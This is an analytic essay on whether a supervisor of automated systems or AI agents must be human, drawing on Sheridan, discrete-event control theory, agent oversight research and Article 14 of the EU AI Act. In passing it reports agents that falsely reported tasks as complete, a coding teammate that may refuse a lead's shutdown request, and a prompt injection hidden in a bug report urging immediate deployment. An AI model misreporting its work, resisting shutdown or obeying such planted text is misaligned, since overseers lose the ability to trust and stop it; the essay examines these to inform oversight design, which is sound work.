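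In distributed supervisory control, a group of agents, which can be people or computers, supervises a highly automated process such as a nuclear power plant. Each has its own responsibility, so one might look after a single subsystem while another coordinates the rest. As in Sheridan's account, the agents configure the system, monitor it, occasionally adjust it and diagnose faults.

This comes closest to dropping the requirement that the supervisor be human, because it puts computers among the supervisors. Read literally, it would even allow a group with no people in it. The systems that the Georgia Tech researchers built did not go that far. In one of them, MOCA, Jones and Mitchell made the supervisor partly artificial but kept a person on the team. The operator could ask the program which activities it currently expected and delegate some of them to it. A team of one person and MOCA performed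 about as well as the usual team of two people.

Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, used "sparse supervisory control" for a few people in command of many unmanned vehicles. Operators had greatly outnumbered vehicles, or at best matched them one to one, and the US Navy researchers wanted to "invert the ratio". "Sparse" refers to the number of people. The continuity condition remains, because a human commander still sets the objectives and must assess the progress of the plan "constantly". Lange and colleagues regarded the arrangement as virtually the same as military command and control, and their paper does not cite Sheridan.

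In practice, supervision is less continuous because one person has to divide attention among the vehicles. A commander who watches eleven vehicles one at a time, for equal periods, leaves each unwatched ten-elevenths of the time. A display of the whole team helps, but it omits most of what each vehicle is doing.

Lange and colleagues worried more about whether a commander would understand what the vehicles were doing. In a simulation, they compared a fixed search pattern with tactics that the vehicles had learned. Seven vehicles patrolled a square area, and the two methods did equally well when threats could appear on any side. When the threats came from only two sides, the learned tactics did significantly better, and when the team grew to eleven vehicles, the learned tactics missed no threats while the fixed pattern hardly improved. But the researchers found the learned behavior hard to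 interpret even in this small test. A commander who saw an unfamiliar maneuver might wrongly stop it or wrongly trust it.

Other engineers began to use "supervisory" for the software itself. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) describes a controller that decides whether a person or an automatic system should do the next job. The probability that the person gets it is

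*P* = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁),

where *p*₀ represents the person's chance of success, given the job and the person's current condition, and *p*₁ the automatic system's. If the person has an even chance and the automatic system would succeed nine times out of ten, the person still gets the job 55 percent of the time. The formula is generous to people, but the roles have changed places. The program hands out the work, and the human operator is one of the two workers it can choose.

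Both uses of the word can also apply to the same machine. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), a software "supervisor" coordinates the robot's parts, and a human operator supervises the whole operation.

### Language models as managers

OFMspert needed a detailed model of the operator's work before it could help with that work. A language model can divide a goal stated in ordinary language into parts without such a model, so it can attempt the planning and teaching that Sheridan had left to people.

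An early example, *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), put a language model in charge of a spacecraft in the video game Kerbal Space Program and tested it on a mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus. Ferrell and Sheridan had moved the fast inner loop to the far end of the link because signals took too long. Maranto wanted to move part of the outer loop there as well, because a probe in an ocean under the ice might have little or no contact with Earth for its entire mission, and a distant supervisor could neither watch it nor send it new subgoals. The models of 2024 planned worse as the missions became more complex. Better prompts and a careful choice of how much authority the model had over the spacecraft both helped.

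In the Stuttgart system, a person makes a request in ordinary language, and the manager draws up a plan and assigns the subtasks. In one excerpt from the log, the manager tells the storage station to fetch a white plastic cylinder. The station's agent starts a conveyor, looks up which shelf holds the cylinder and has a robot arm pick it up. The log records the time of each step to the second. Each agent subscribes to the log entries that concern it and uses them to choose the next command.

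Xia and colleagues call the agents that run the equipment "operators", a term that referred to the human at the top in Sheridan's definition. These agents are programs in the inner loop. The human user reads reports by a third kind of agent, which summarizes the log.

By 2026 developers were using artificial supervisors in their daily work. Groth began using one because he had become the only connection between his agents. He copied bug reports from one conversation to another and tried to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's coding tool, the Codex app, began to let one agent start others and message them. Groth delegated the coordination to an agent, and within two weeks his agents had made more changes to one of his applications than he had in five years. He still describes himself as the bottleneck, since the decisions come to him.

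Most writers who cite Sheridan on today's agents still keep the supervisor human. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from his five tasks to study how developers supervise coding agents, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) builds on the same tasks for oversight that a person arranges in advance. Writers have relaxed the continuity condition gradually and less explicitly. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) monitor their agents in real time, but they also supervise in ways that don't require watching the agents run. They configure them beforehand to prevent particular mistakes, revise plans with them before they start, and review the results afterwards.

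### What has to remain

Without its two conditions, the definition could cover anything that affects anything else. Four requirements prevent this: the supervised system must have an inner loop separate from the supervisor, and the supervisor must have the authority to set subgoals, a channel for information, and the power to intervene.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) condenses the supervisor's side of Sheridan's definition into three abilities: to command the system according to its specifications, to monitor whether it performs as required, and to identify and correct abnormal behavior. The paper assigns these abilities to a human, but none of them requires the supervisor to be human. The separate inner loop comes from the other half of Sheridan's definition.

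Without a separate inner loop, the supervisor is part of the control loop, like a person who heats a room by adjusting a gas valve by hand.

An experiment at MIT shows what setting a subgoal involves. Sheridan reports that his student Leon Charny gave people a grid in which every position carried a reward, and asked them to find the path with the highest total, moving only between adjacent positions. People could not reliably find the best path by eye, even though brighter points marked the higher rewards. They did little better when they chose a few points and the computer connected them by always taking the most rewarding next step. They did much better when they chose the points and the computer calculated the best route between them. This was also faster than calculating the whole path, because the person's choices ruled out large parts of the grid. Each chosen point was a subgoal, because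 the person decided where the path had to go and the computer worked out how to get there.

Reacting to a system's output is weaker than supervising it. Rakova and Chowdhury apply Sheridan's diagram to recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or product to show. The list of recommendations replaces the display in his diagram, and the user's feedback replaces the controls. A user who skips a video influences the next choice, but the company has usually set the system's goal. Unless users can change that goal, they supply data but don't supervise the system.

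A person can also have the channel without the power to intervene, or the reverse. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop, in which a person only receives information, from a control loop, in which the person also sends instructions back. Someone with only an information loop can watch but not intervene, and someone with a stop button but no information is not much better off, because they cannot know when to press it.

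*Embodied Supervision* (2024) uses the term differently, describing supervisory control as an arrangement in which information passes only from the autonomous agent to the person. In its experiment, a hidden human operator played the part of the automation. Participants could see the operator's commands, feel them through a moving control in their hand, or receive no sign of them. This is a sensible way to study how well people follow a machine's planned actions, and it isolates monitoring from the other four tasks. But the description is too broad to serve as a general definition, since it would count any passenger who watches a car's navigation screen as a supervisor.

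### Six cases

The four requirements rule out some devices that have a supervisor's name or part of a supervisor's job, and they admit some simple ones.

| Case | Separate inner loop | Sets subgoals | Receives information | Can intervene | Supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on a simple boiler | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Setpoint scheduler | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Agent that assigns work to coding agents | yes | yes | yes | with limits | yes |
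| Filter that can only block | yes | no | yes | only by blocking | no |
| Person alerted once a month | yes | yes | monthly | if damage is slow | depends on the process |
| Person who approves everything | only between approvals | yes | yes | yes | depends on the interval |

A thermostat and a simple boiler form a single inner loop, because the boiler has no loop of its own and burns when the thermostat switches it on. Measuring the temperature and turning the boiler off therefore only resemble monitoring and intervening. The thermostat also can't change its target, which somebody else has set.

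A setpoint scheduler raises a thermostat's target temperature at six in the morning and lowers it at ten at night. The thermostat runs an inner control loop, and the scheduler gives that loop its subgoals. The scheduler still does not meet the definition of supervisory control because it receives no information back, so it raises the target at six even if a window is open or the boiler has broken down.

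A scheduler meets all four requirements if it also measures the room temperature and starts earlier or sets a higher target when the house is slow to warm up. Counting such a simple device as a supervisor is consistent with Sheridan and Hennessy, whose elevator operator supervised a handful of relays. If the supervised machine can be that simple, there is no obvious reason why the supervisor can't be, once the definition no longer requires a human. Some readers will still take this as a sign that the test is too easy to pass.

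An agent that leads a team of coding agents meets the definition more clearly. In Claude Code, each teammate runs its own cycle of choosing an action and reading the result. The lead divides the work into tasks, although a teammate that has finished one can pick up the next by itself. The lead also gets a notification when a teammate finishes and can send new instructions.

The lead agent's power to intervene has limits. According to Anthropic's guide, the lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may refuse and give a reason. The human user can stop any teammate with a single key. A teammate can be required to submit a plan before it changes anything, but Claude Code approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it. An agent also cannot give another agent permission on the user's behalf. The lead is a supervisor because it can redirect the work, although it does not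 examine every plan and cannot always halt its team.

Claude Code also has a mode in which a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, reads every message between agents before delivery. The classifier can only block messages. It does not tell the agents what to do instead, and they run their own loops. It would still count as a supervisor in supervisory control theory, where automata also work by disabling certain events, as *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) describes.

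A harder version of this case comes from Station, a simulated research community in which several language models propose and run experiments. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, added an agent titled "Supervisor". Each researcher must submit a proposal to it and commit to the proposed direction for at least 60 of a run's 300 rounds. The Supervisor then monitors progress, rejects almost every request to change direction early, and orders researchers to stop if they break the commitment. It is also instructed not to choose anyone's direction and to approve most first proposals.

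So the researchers write the subgoals and the Supervisor makes them binding. A manager who approves an employee's plan and holds the employee to it is still managing. By that standard Station's Supervisor qualifies, but only barely, because its approval is nearly automatic and so involves little authority. The arrangement may still have some effect. On one task, the agents rediscovered 76 percent of the findings in a paper they had not seen, compared with 58 percent when Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and a second mechanism that made the agents periodically review their own work. Because they removed the two together, it is unclear how much the Supervisor contributed.

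Whether a person who gets one alert a month is a supervisor depends on what can go wrong in a month. If a program runs a greenhouse and the monthly report shows that the plants are growing a little slowly, the grower can still correct the temperature. If a program trades shares, it could lose all the money on the second day, and its owner would find out too late to intervene, even with a working stop button. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who arrives after the consequential change does not have meaningful control. The interval between reports, plus the time it takes to decide and send a command, has to be shorter than the time a fault takes to do irreversible damage.

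The last case is manual control with good suggestions from the system. Requiring a person's approval for every action makes it look like the safest case, but it also means that the system has no separate inner loop and that work stops whenever the person is away.

A supervisor can give approval at longer intervals and leave the machine to work by itself in between. The bolting robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* starts each new step only after the operator has validated the result of the last one, but within a step it can use its own sensors and automatic routines. Gölles (2026), in *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, describes much longer intervals. His nine agents prepare meetings, draft quotes and write content for his business, and each receives work in its own inbox. Nothing goes out without his approval, and he alone talks to customers. Gölles is a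 fairly strict supervisor, but he still fits Sheridan's definition because the agents can do a great deal by themselves between approvals.

A person can also approve everything. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading still meets all four requirements, because they receive the information and could refuse. The requirements concern what a supervisor is able to do, not whether the supervisor does it.

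## The view that a supervisor must be a person

A program can meet all four of those requirements, so anyone who wants to keep the condition that a supervisor be human has to name something else a supervisor needs that only a person can supply. The arguments for keeping it concern where goals come from, who is accountable for harm, and what European law requires.

### Where goals come from

Sheridan and Hennessy open their workshop report by calling supervisory control a "human activity". The definition alone settles little, since anyone can change it. Their argument for it is that a supervisory control system can "never be completely closed", because a person must be able to set subgoals.

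A thermostat's loop is closed in the ordinary sense, but a *completely* closed system would also have to find its own targets. The obstacle is that nobody can write down all the equations and criteria that an automatic controller needs, which is also why the workshop's members preferred human supervisors in nonroutine circumstances. The criteria would have to form an objective function, a formula that scores each possible outcome. But each person usually has a different objective function, and nobody can state theirs except in vague words.

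Take a heating controller that picks the room temperature *T* by minimizing

*J* = (20 − *T*)² + *λ*(*T* − 5).

The first term measures discomfort, the second stands for the gas used when it is 5 degrees outside, and *λ* is the weight the household puts on saving gas. The minimum lies at *T* = 20 − *λ*/2, so a *λ* of 2 gives 19 degrees and a *λ* of 6 gives 17. The calculation gives the right temperature only once *λ* has been chosen, and the people in the house may well disagree about *λ*. A second program could choose it, but somebody would have to pick the weights in that program's own objective function, and the same would be true of any program added above it.

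This is a good argument that goals have to come from outside the loop, but a weaker one that a person has to stand directly outside every loop. In the hierarchy that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, goals pass down from level to level, and the reasons for a decision at one level lie at the level above. A program in the middle can take a goal from above and derive subgoals from it, and Sheridan and Hennessy allowed for such programs. Groth, for example, decides what his applications are for, and his lead agent divides the work among the agents that build them. As far as goals are concerned, one person at the top seems to be enough.

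Someone who holds that a supervisor must be a person can answer that the middle levels do more than pass goals on. If nobody at the top can state the objective exactly, each level below has to fill in what is missing. Suppose Groth told his lead agent to make an application faster, and the agent had a builder remove a feature that few people use. A program would then have made a judgment about what users value.

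The answer is correct about what happens in the middle, but it applies equally to human middle managers, who routinely fill in the details of vague instructions. Organizations handle this by telling them which decisions to refer upward. Sheridan and Hennessy similarly advise designers to let the supervisor get information and exercise control at *any* level of the system, because the designer cannot know in advance which events will call for it. A system can meet this requirement without a person stationed at every level, as long as a person can reach each one.

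Their example of a nuclear power plant also suggests where people matter most. In an extreme emergency, the plant's safeguards insert the boron rods and inject coolant automatically, and the operator takes the follow-up actions. The operator manages less threatening failures entirely. Speed is presumably the main reason for this division, but the division also fits the argument about goals. Nobody disputes the goal when a reactor is overheating, whereas a minor fault raises the question of whether to keep the plant running.

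### Tracking and tracing

The workshop raised, but did not answer, the question of whether the operator, the computer or the designers are responsible for a system's performance. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a double bind for an operator whose computer proposes a solution. The operator can reject the solution, perhaps after looking for reasons to call the computer unreliable, or can give up the decision altogether because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. The bind is worse when the operator can't tell how the computer reached its answer.

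Philosophers have since tried to specify when a person in that position has what they call meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* recounts two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behavior to depend on the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that different reasons would have led to different behavior. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design or operation to understand what the system can do and to be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

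Tracking is difficult because some reasons are more closely tied to an action than others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the immediate reasons proximal and the broader plans and values distal. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to the proximal reasons for braking, merging and giving way, yet fail to follow the driver's distal plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

Neither condition strictly requires a human supervisor. Tracking specifies whose reasons the car's behavior should reflect, and a program could check whether it does. Tracing does require a person, but that person could be an engineer who designed the car and has never watched it drive. The claim that a supervisor must be human therefore needs a further argument that the responsible person should also be the one who supervises.

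### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues try to show this for AI agents. They accept that nobody can usefully follow an agent step by step, partly because people monitor poorly over long periods and constant intervention would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They therefore move most of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts.

The main example is a research group head who has an agent manage her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, she would be back to dealing with her own mail. If she only reviewed overall patterns from time to time, the agent could work freely, but her review would be too coarse to protect much of what she cares about.

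The agent then makes two mistakes, each time following the proximal reasons and overlooking a distal one. Over a week, it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, and she regards mentoring students as one of her main duties. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to people who ask about it. Each recipient is a colleague with a plausible interest, but after half a dozen such messages the confidential text is circulating widely.

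The remedy that Baum and colleagues propose is a "normative agenda", a written statement of the conditions under which the agent may act for her. It has four kinds of content. The entries in the last column are illustrations of what hers might contain:

| Content | What it settles | For the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | what to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | answer mail promptly, but put students before the press |
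| Authorization boundaries | which actions, data and contacts are allowed | never forward unpublished work without asking |
| Considerations | values to weigh where the rules give no answer | her duty to mentor, her institute's confidentiality norms |
| Escalation triggers | when to stop and hand the matter to her | a second refusal to the same student |

She can't write all of this in advance, and the proposal doesn't require her to. Much of the agenda comes from her roles as a supervisor of students and an employee of an institute with its own rules. The entries are also defaults that further facts can override. For example, she may be happy for the agent to turn down unknown journalists, but not one who turns out to be an old collaborator. Even a longer list of rules wouldn't cover every such case, so the agent also needs her reasons.

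After the agent runs, the supervisor inspects what it did. She learns nothing from a single refusal, but after a week of them she realizes that she cares more about supervision requests than she had written in the agenda. She revises it, and the agent works under the new version until the next inspection. Baum and colleagues map this cycle onto Sheridan's tasks. The supervisor plans and teaches before the run and learns after it. During the run, she monitors and intervenes mainly when an escalation trigger calls her in. The supervisor is still human, but she no longer has to supervise continuously.

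This works well for the refused students, since she can apologize and offer new appointments, but less well for the manuscript. Six people may have it by the first inspection, and revising the agenda won't get it back. An escalation trigger would have prevented this only if she had thought of the danger beforehand. Like any occasional supervision, the method requires reports to arrive before irreversible damage occurs, and the agenda can extend the time available only for harms that somebody foresaw.

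### Answering for an agent

The head of the group does not have to watch the agent, but in exchange she remains answerable for what it does. This draws on strict moral answerability, an idea Kiener developed in earlier work. Being answerable means owing an explanation and justification to those with the standing to demand one, here the neglected student or the collaborator whose draft leaked. She can be answerable without deserving blame, which is appropriate only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. She may be able to justify the refusals because more urgent commitments really did come first, or she may have an excuse because she could not reasonably have known that the agenda was flawed.

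"Strict" means that she owes this answer even if she did nothing wrong. Suppose she wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the logs conscientiously, but a confidential draft still leaked through an interaction that nobody had seen before. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, because being answerable requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and she had none. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. She had no chance to stop this leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against them.

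Kiener's reply is convincing for answerability because being answerable is a light burden. It means owing someone an explanation, which a careful person can give without shame. The reply would be much less convincing as a ground for punishment. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

They also allow several parties to be answerable at once. If she wrote a clear agenda and the software failed to follow it, the software's provider is answerable too. She is no less responsible, since they don't regard responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide.

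This account favors a person because it requires a supervisor to be answerable. A program can generate an explanation, perhaps a fuller one than a human supervisor could give, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the program to *owe* the student an explanation or to apologize to her. On this account, then, only a human can be a supervisor for now.

The best reply is that the supervisor need not be the person who is responsible. Suppose the head of the group assigns a second agent to supervise the first, with instructions to read its log every few minutes and stop it if confidential material goes out. The immediate supervisor is now a program. The head chose it, wrote its instructions and could have chosen a different arrangement, so she had the earlier opportunity that Kiener requires. She is as responsible as before, and the leak may well stop after one message instead of six. Responsibility,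 like goals, therefore requires a person only at the top level, and the supervisors below can be people or programs.

That reply has a weakness, because she can explain less with each layer she adds. Baum and colleagues insist that the student is still owed an answer when nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. But "my supervising agent saw no problem" is a poor answer, and someone with many layers beneath her might have little else to offer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the power to do it. How much she must be able to explain remains an open question. Baum and colleagues confine their account to one person in charge of one or more agents, and they leave to later work deployments in which responsibility also runs through interactions among the agents.

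They also concede that agendas and inspection records can become paperwork that satisfies an auditor but changes nothing. To prevent this, they set three requirements for the technology. It must be possible to express the agenda as reasons, to compare the agent's conduct with it, and to make revisions take effect promptly. They think organizations should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet these requirements, and they doubt that current agents meet them. They cite a 2026 study in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. A person who inspected only the agents' own reports would have missed this, so the inspection after a run needs evidence from another source, and an independent monitoring program is an obvious candidate.

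### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires human oversight for some uses of AI. The AI Act puts systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights in a high-risk category. Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, requires providers to design these systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The term means human beings, as opposed to companies or other legal entities, so it excludes programs.

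The article then lists what the design must enable these people to do. As Baum and colleagues set it out, they must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers supply the means of oversight. The organizations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

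Under the Act's stricter rule for biometric identification, two natural persons should verify a match before the deployer acts on it, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A second person may help less than expected, because responsibility could diffuse between the two. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

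None of these requirements applies yet. Those for most high-risk uses were to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late, and in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

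The scope is also limited. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration among the fields Annex III covers. An agent that sifts job applications falls within it, but one that only answers a professor's mail probably does not. An organization that builds a sifting agent for its own use also takes on the provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The agent remains covered even if a person checks its results.

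It is less clear whether automated monitoring can count toward compliance, because Article 14 does not address it explicitly. It very probably can count as part of the human overseer's equipment. The article mentions interface tools, and the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*) calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, alongside the people assigned to oversee it. Baum and colleagues argue that tripwires, uncertainty thresholds that trigger warnings, and automatic handovers to a person all help meet the requirements on overriding and stopping. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity that technology may support, and their scheme requires personnel but not technology. Baum, Langer and Laux worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent. The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying these articles,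 which could settle the point.

In a hospital, for example, one AI system might search brain scans for bleeding, while separate software flags possible misdiagnoses for a senior radiologist to audit. Gaube and colleagues use a similar case. The flags help the radiologist detect anomalies, as Article 14 requires. But if the hospital relied on the software alone and gave nobody the time or authority to act on the flags, it would breach Article 26 however accurate the flags were.

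The Act less clearly supports continual human monitoring. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda written in advance is compatible with Article 14, since effective oversight of an agent can hardly mean reading every step. That seems right, but an agenda and a weekly inspection would not be enough, because the overseer must also be able to interrupt the system while it is running. The escalation triggers, and somebody who responds to them, are therefore legally as well as practically necessary. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether setting an agenda could count as such a modification.

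The law determines whom a hospital must appoint, but it doesn't establish that only a person can supervise. A legislature can require a human overseer without showing that a program in the same position would fail to supervise. Article 14 also allows a program to supervise other programs, provided that people can effectively oversee the result. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Mondaq summarizes, would treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system. An employer that put a supervising agent over its application-sifting agent would probably have one high-risk system made of two agents, and would still need a person to oversee both.

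## The view that any system can be a supervisor

On a functional view, "supervisor" names a position, so an agent that an employer puts in charge of another agent is a supervisor. The term works like "landlord", which can apply to a person, a company or a city because it describes a relation to a building and its tenants. Likewise, anything that stands in the right relation to a system with its own inner loop would be a supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy already treated the lower position this way, since their elevator's "computer" was a handful of relays. The functional view extends this treatment to the upper position.

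The clearest form of the view is supervisory control theory, the branch of mathematics in which the supervisor is an automaton. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), showed how to construct such a supervisor from a description of the behavior that an engineer wants. Their use of the word has a different origin from Sheridan's. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), the theory grew out of control engineering and the study of automata around 1980. Ramadge and Wonham chose "supervisor" for something that prevents events, because a "controller" conventionally forces them. The first reactions ranged from indifference to hostility. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the paper.

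### Events and permissions

A discrete-event system changes in sudden steps, called events, such as a machine starting or a network losing a packet. The basic theory represents the order of events but not the time between them. A history is therefore a string of events, and *L* is the set of all histories that could occur without interference.

Some events are controllable, meaning that something outside the system can prevent them, as when an operator keeps a machine from starting. Others, such as a breakdown, are uncontrollable. The supervisor is a rule *f* that assigns to each history *w* a set *f*(*w*) of events that may come next. This set must include every uncontrollable event, because the supervisor cannot prevent those. The system then determines which of the permitted events occurs.

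The engineer also writes down *K*, the set of acceptable histories. Let *K̄* be those histories together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the system to *K* only if *K* meets the controllability condition,

*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

If an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable history, the history extended by that event must also be acceptable. Otherwise, the system can leave *K* through an event that no supervisor can block.

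Many reasonable requirements fail this condition. Forbidding every controllable event would often be safe, but nothing useful would happen. Ramadge and Wonham therefore look for the largest part of *K* that meets the condition. They explain in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) that there is always exactly one, because combining all the sets of histories within *K* that meet the condition produces a set that also meets it. An uncontrollable event after a history from any of these sets leads to another history in that same set. The supervisor that enforces the combined set is maximally permissive, since any other rule that keeps the system within *K* forbids at least as much. If the combined set is empty, no supervisor can keep the system within *K*.

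Engineers usually also want the supervised system to be nonblocking, meaning it can always finish its task. *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* applies these ideas to a large Océ printer. The supervisor must allow maintenance in time to protect print quality, while interrupting print jobs as little as possible.

The condition does not refer to what the supervisor is made of. A person operating the start button faces the same uncontrollable events as a program and must withhold permission at the same moments. This is the best argument for the functional view, and a small factory illustrates it.

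### Two machines and a one-part buffer

The example comes from the 1987 paper, and Villa and Zavatteri's *Class Notes on Supervisory Control* works through it in detail. A first machine takes workpieces from an unlimited supply and puts each finished one into a buffer that holds one part. A second machine takes parts from the buffer. Each machine is idle, working or broken down, and has four events: start, finish, break and repair. The supervisor can forbid a start or a repair, but it cannot prevent a machine from finishing or breaking.

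Suppose the only requirement is that the buffer must never hold more than one part. The supervisor cannot stop the first machine from finishing while the buffer is full, because finishing is uncontrollable. Write *s*₁ and *f*₁ for the first machine's start and finish, and *s*₂ for the second machine's start. After the history *s*₁*f*₁*s*₁, one part is in the buffer and the first machine is working on another. This history meets the requirement, but *f*₁ can follow and overflow the buffer. The supervisor must therefore rule out *s*₁*f*₁*s*₁ as well, which it can do because the last event is a start, and starts are controllable. The first machine therefore may not start while the buffer is full. It may start again once *s*₂ occurs and the second machine takes the part.

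The general method works backward in the same way. It removes every forbidden state, then every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. It also removes states from which the system could no longer finish its task. The supervisor then forbids exactly the controllable events that would lead out of the remaining states.

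A stricter rule would also prevent an overflow by making the first machine wait until the second had finished its part, not just picked it up. But the two machines would then never work at the same time, so the stricter rule would reduce production without making the buffer any safer.

Villa and Zavatteri add three requirements. The second machine may start only when a part is waiting, the first may not start while the second is broken, and if both are broken, the second must be repaired first. The supervisor forbids an action in only five of the supervised factory's 12 possible states. In four it keeps the first machine from starting, and in the fifth it postpones that machine's repair.

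The rule about repairs also reveals a weakness of a supervisor that can only grant or withhold permission. By itself, the rule keeps anyone from repairing the first machine too early, but it cannot make anyone repair it afterwards. The second machine could break down and be repaired repeatedly while the first stays broken.

Size and missing information are harder practical problems. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have almost ten million combined states, and much of the later research deals with this growth. If the supervisor cannot tell which of two events happened, it has to be ready for both, and in general there is no longer a single most permissive rule. For example, if the factory's sensors detected nothing the second machine did, the supervisor could never safely permit another start after the first part went into the buffer.

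### Supervising an agent

Unlike a factory system that follows a fixed routine, an artificial agent chooses among actions, so a supervisor can restrict some choices and leave the rest to the agent. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) describes how to customize an existing agent's behavior while preserving as much of its autonomy as possible. The events it classes as uncontrollable include accidents in the outside world and anything the agent must remain free to decide.

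Their example is an agent that takes an express shipment from a warehouse to a café. After the first stretch of road, it can turn onto road *a* or road *c*. Road *c* leads to a place where bad weather or road maintenance may delay it, and an express shipment must never be late. The supervisor can't prevent these delays, so it forbids road *c*. Road *a* leads to a point from which two roads continue to the café, one of them open only at night. The supervisor lets the agent choose between these two roads because both are acceptable. The turn corresponds to a start in the buffer problem, and the delay corresponds to a finish.

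A real delivery network has too many roads for one calculation, so Banihashemi and colleagues describe the agent at two levels. The upper level includes only whole routes, deliveries and delays, and the lower level includes individual roads, unloading and signatures. A supervisor at the upper level rules out the route through road *c*. The lower-level calculation then proceeds one step at a time and covers only the roads that make up a permitted route. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this gives the agent exactly the freedom that a single calculation at the level of roads would have given it.

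The most important condition is that whatever appears controllable in the supervisor's model must be controllable at the level below. For example, "send by courier" and "send by ordinary mail" might both begin with handing the parcel to the same clerk, who then decides which service to use. A supervisor whose model contains only the two options might permit one and forbid the other, but all it can actually forbid is handing over the parcel, which rules out both. Wonham and colleagues describe a similar problem in discrete-event hierarchies, where the level below may do less than the high-level "manager" permitted. Giving the manager a more detailed model solves this, but a sufficiently detailed model can become larger than the model of the level below, in which case the hierarchy no longer simplifies the problem.

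### A harness for tool calls

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, place a supervisor of this type, the harness, between a language model and its tools. Their example is an agent that prepares software releases. It plans a change to a program, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and deploys the new version. An attacker might hide a sentence in a bug report that tells the agent to deploy at once. A rule in the model's instructions gives little protection, because the attacker's sentence reaches the model in the same way as the rule. The harness records what has happened so far and blocks any action whose conditions have not been met. It does not try to detect malicious messages.

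The record is a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold marks. Each action removes marks from some places and adds marks to others. An approval puts one mark in the place for approvals, and a deployment removes one, so at any time

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0.

If there are no approvals at the start, each deployment needs its own approval. The agent cannot use an approval twice, however persuasively the attacker words the request. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the version that the person approved, so the agent can't substitute another version afterwards.

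The harness carries out a tool call only if it passes four checks. The call must correspond to an action in the net, a separate program must accept its details, the necessary marks must be present, and the supervisor must permit it. The supervisor's check is needed because an action that is possible now may lead to trouble that nobody can stop later. Gu and Zhu treat the results of tool calls, outside incidents and people's decisions as uncontrollable.

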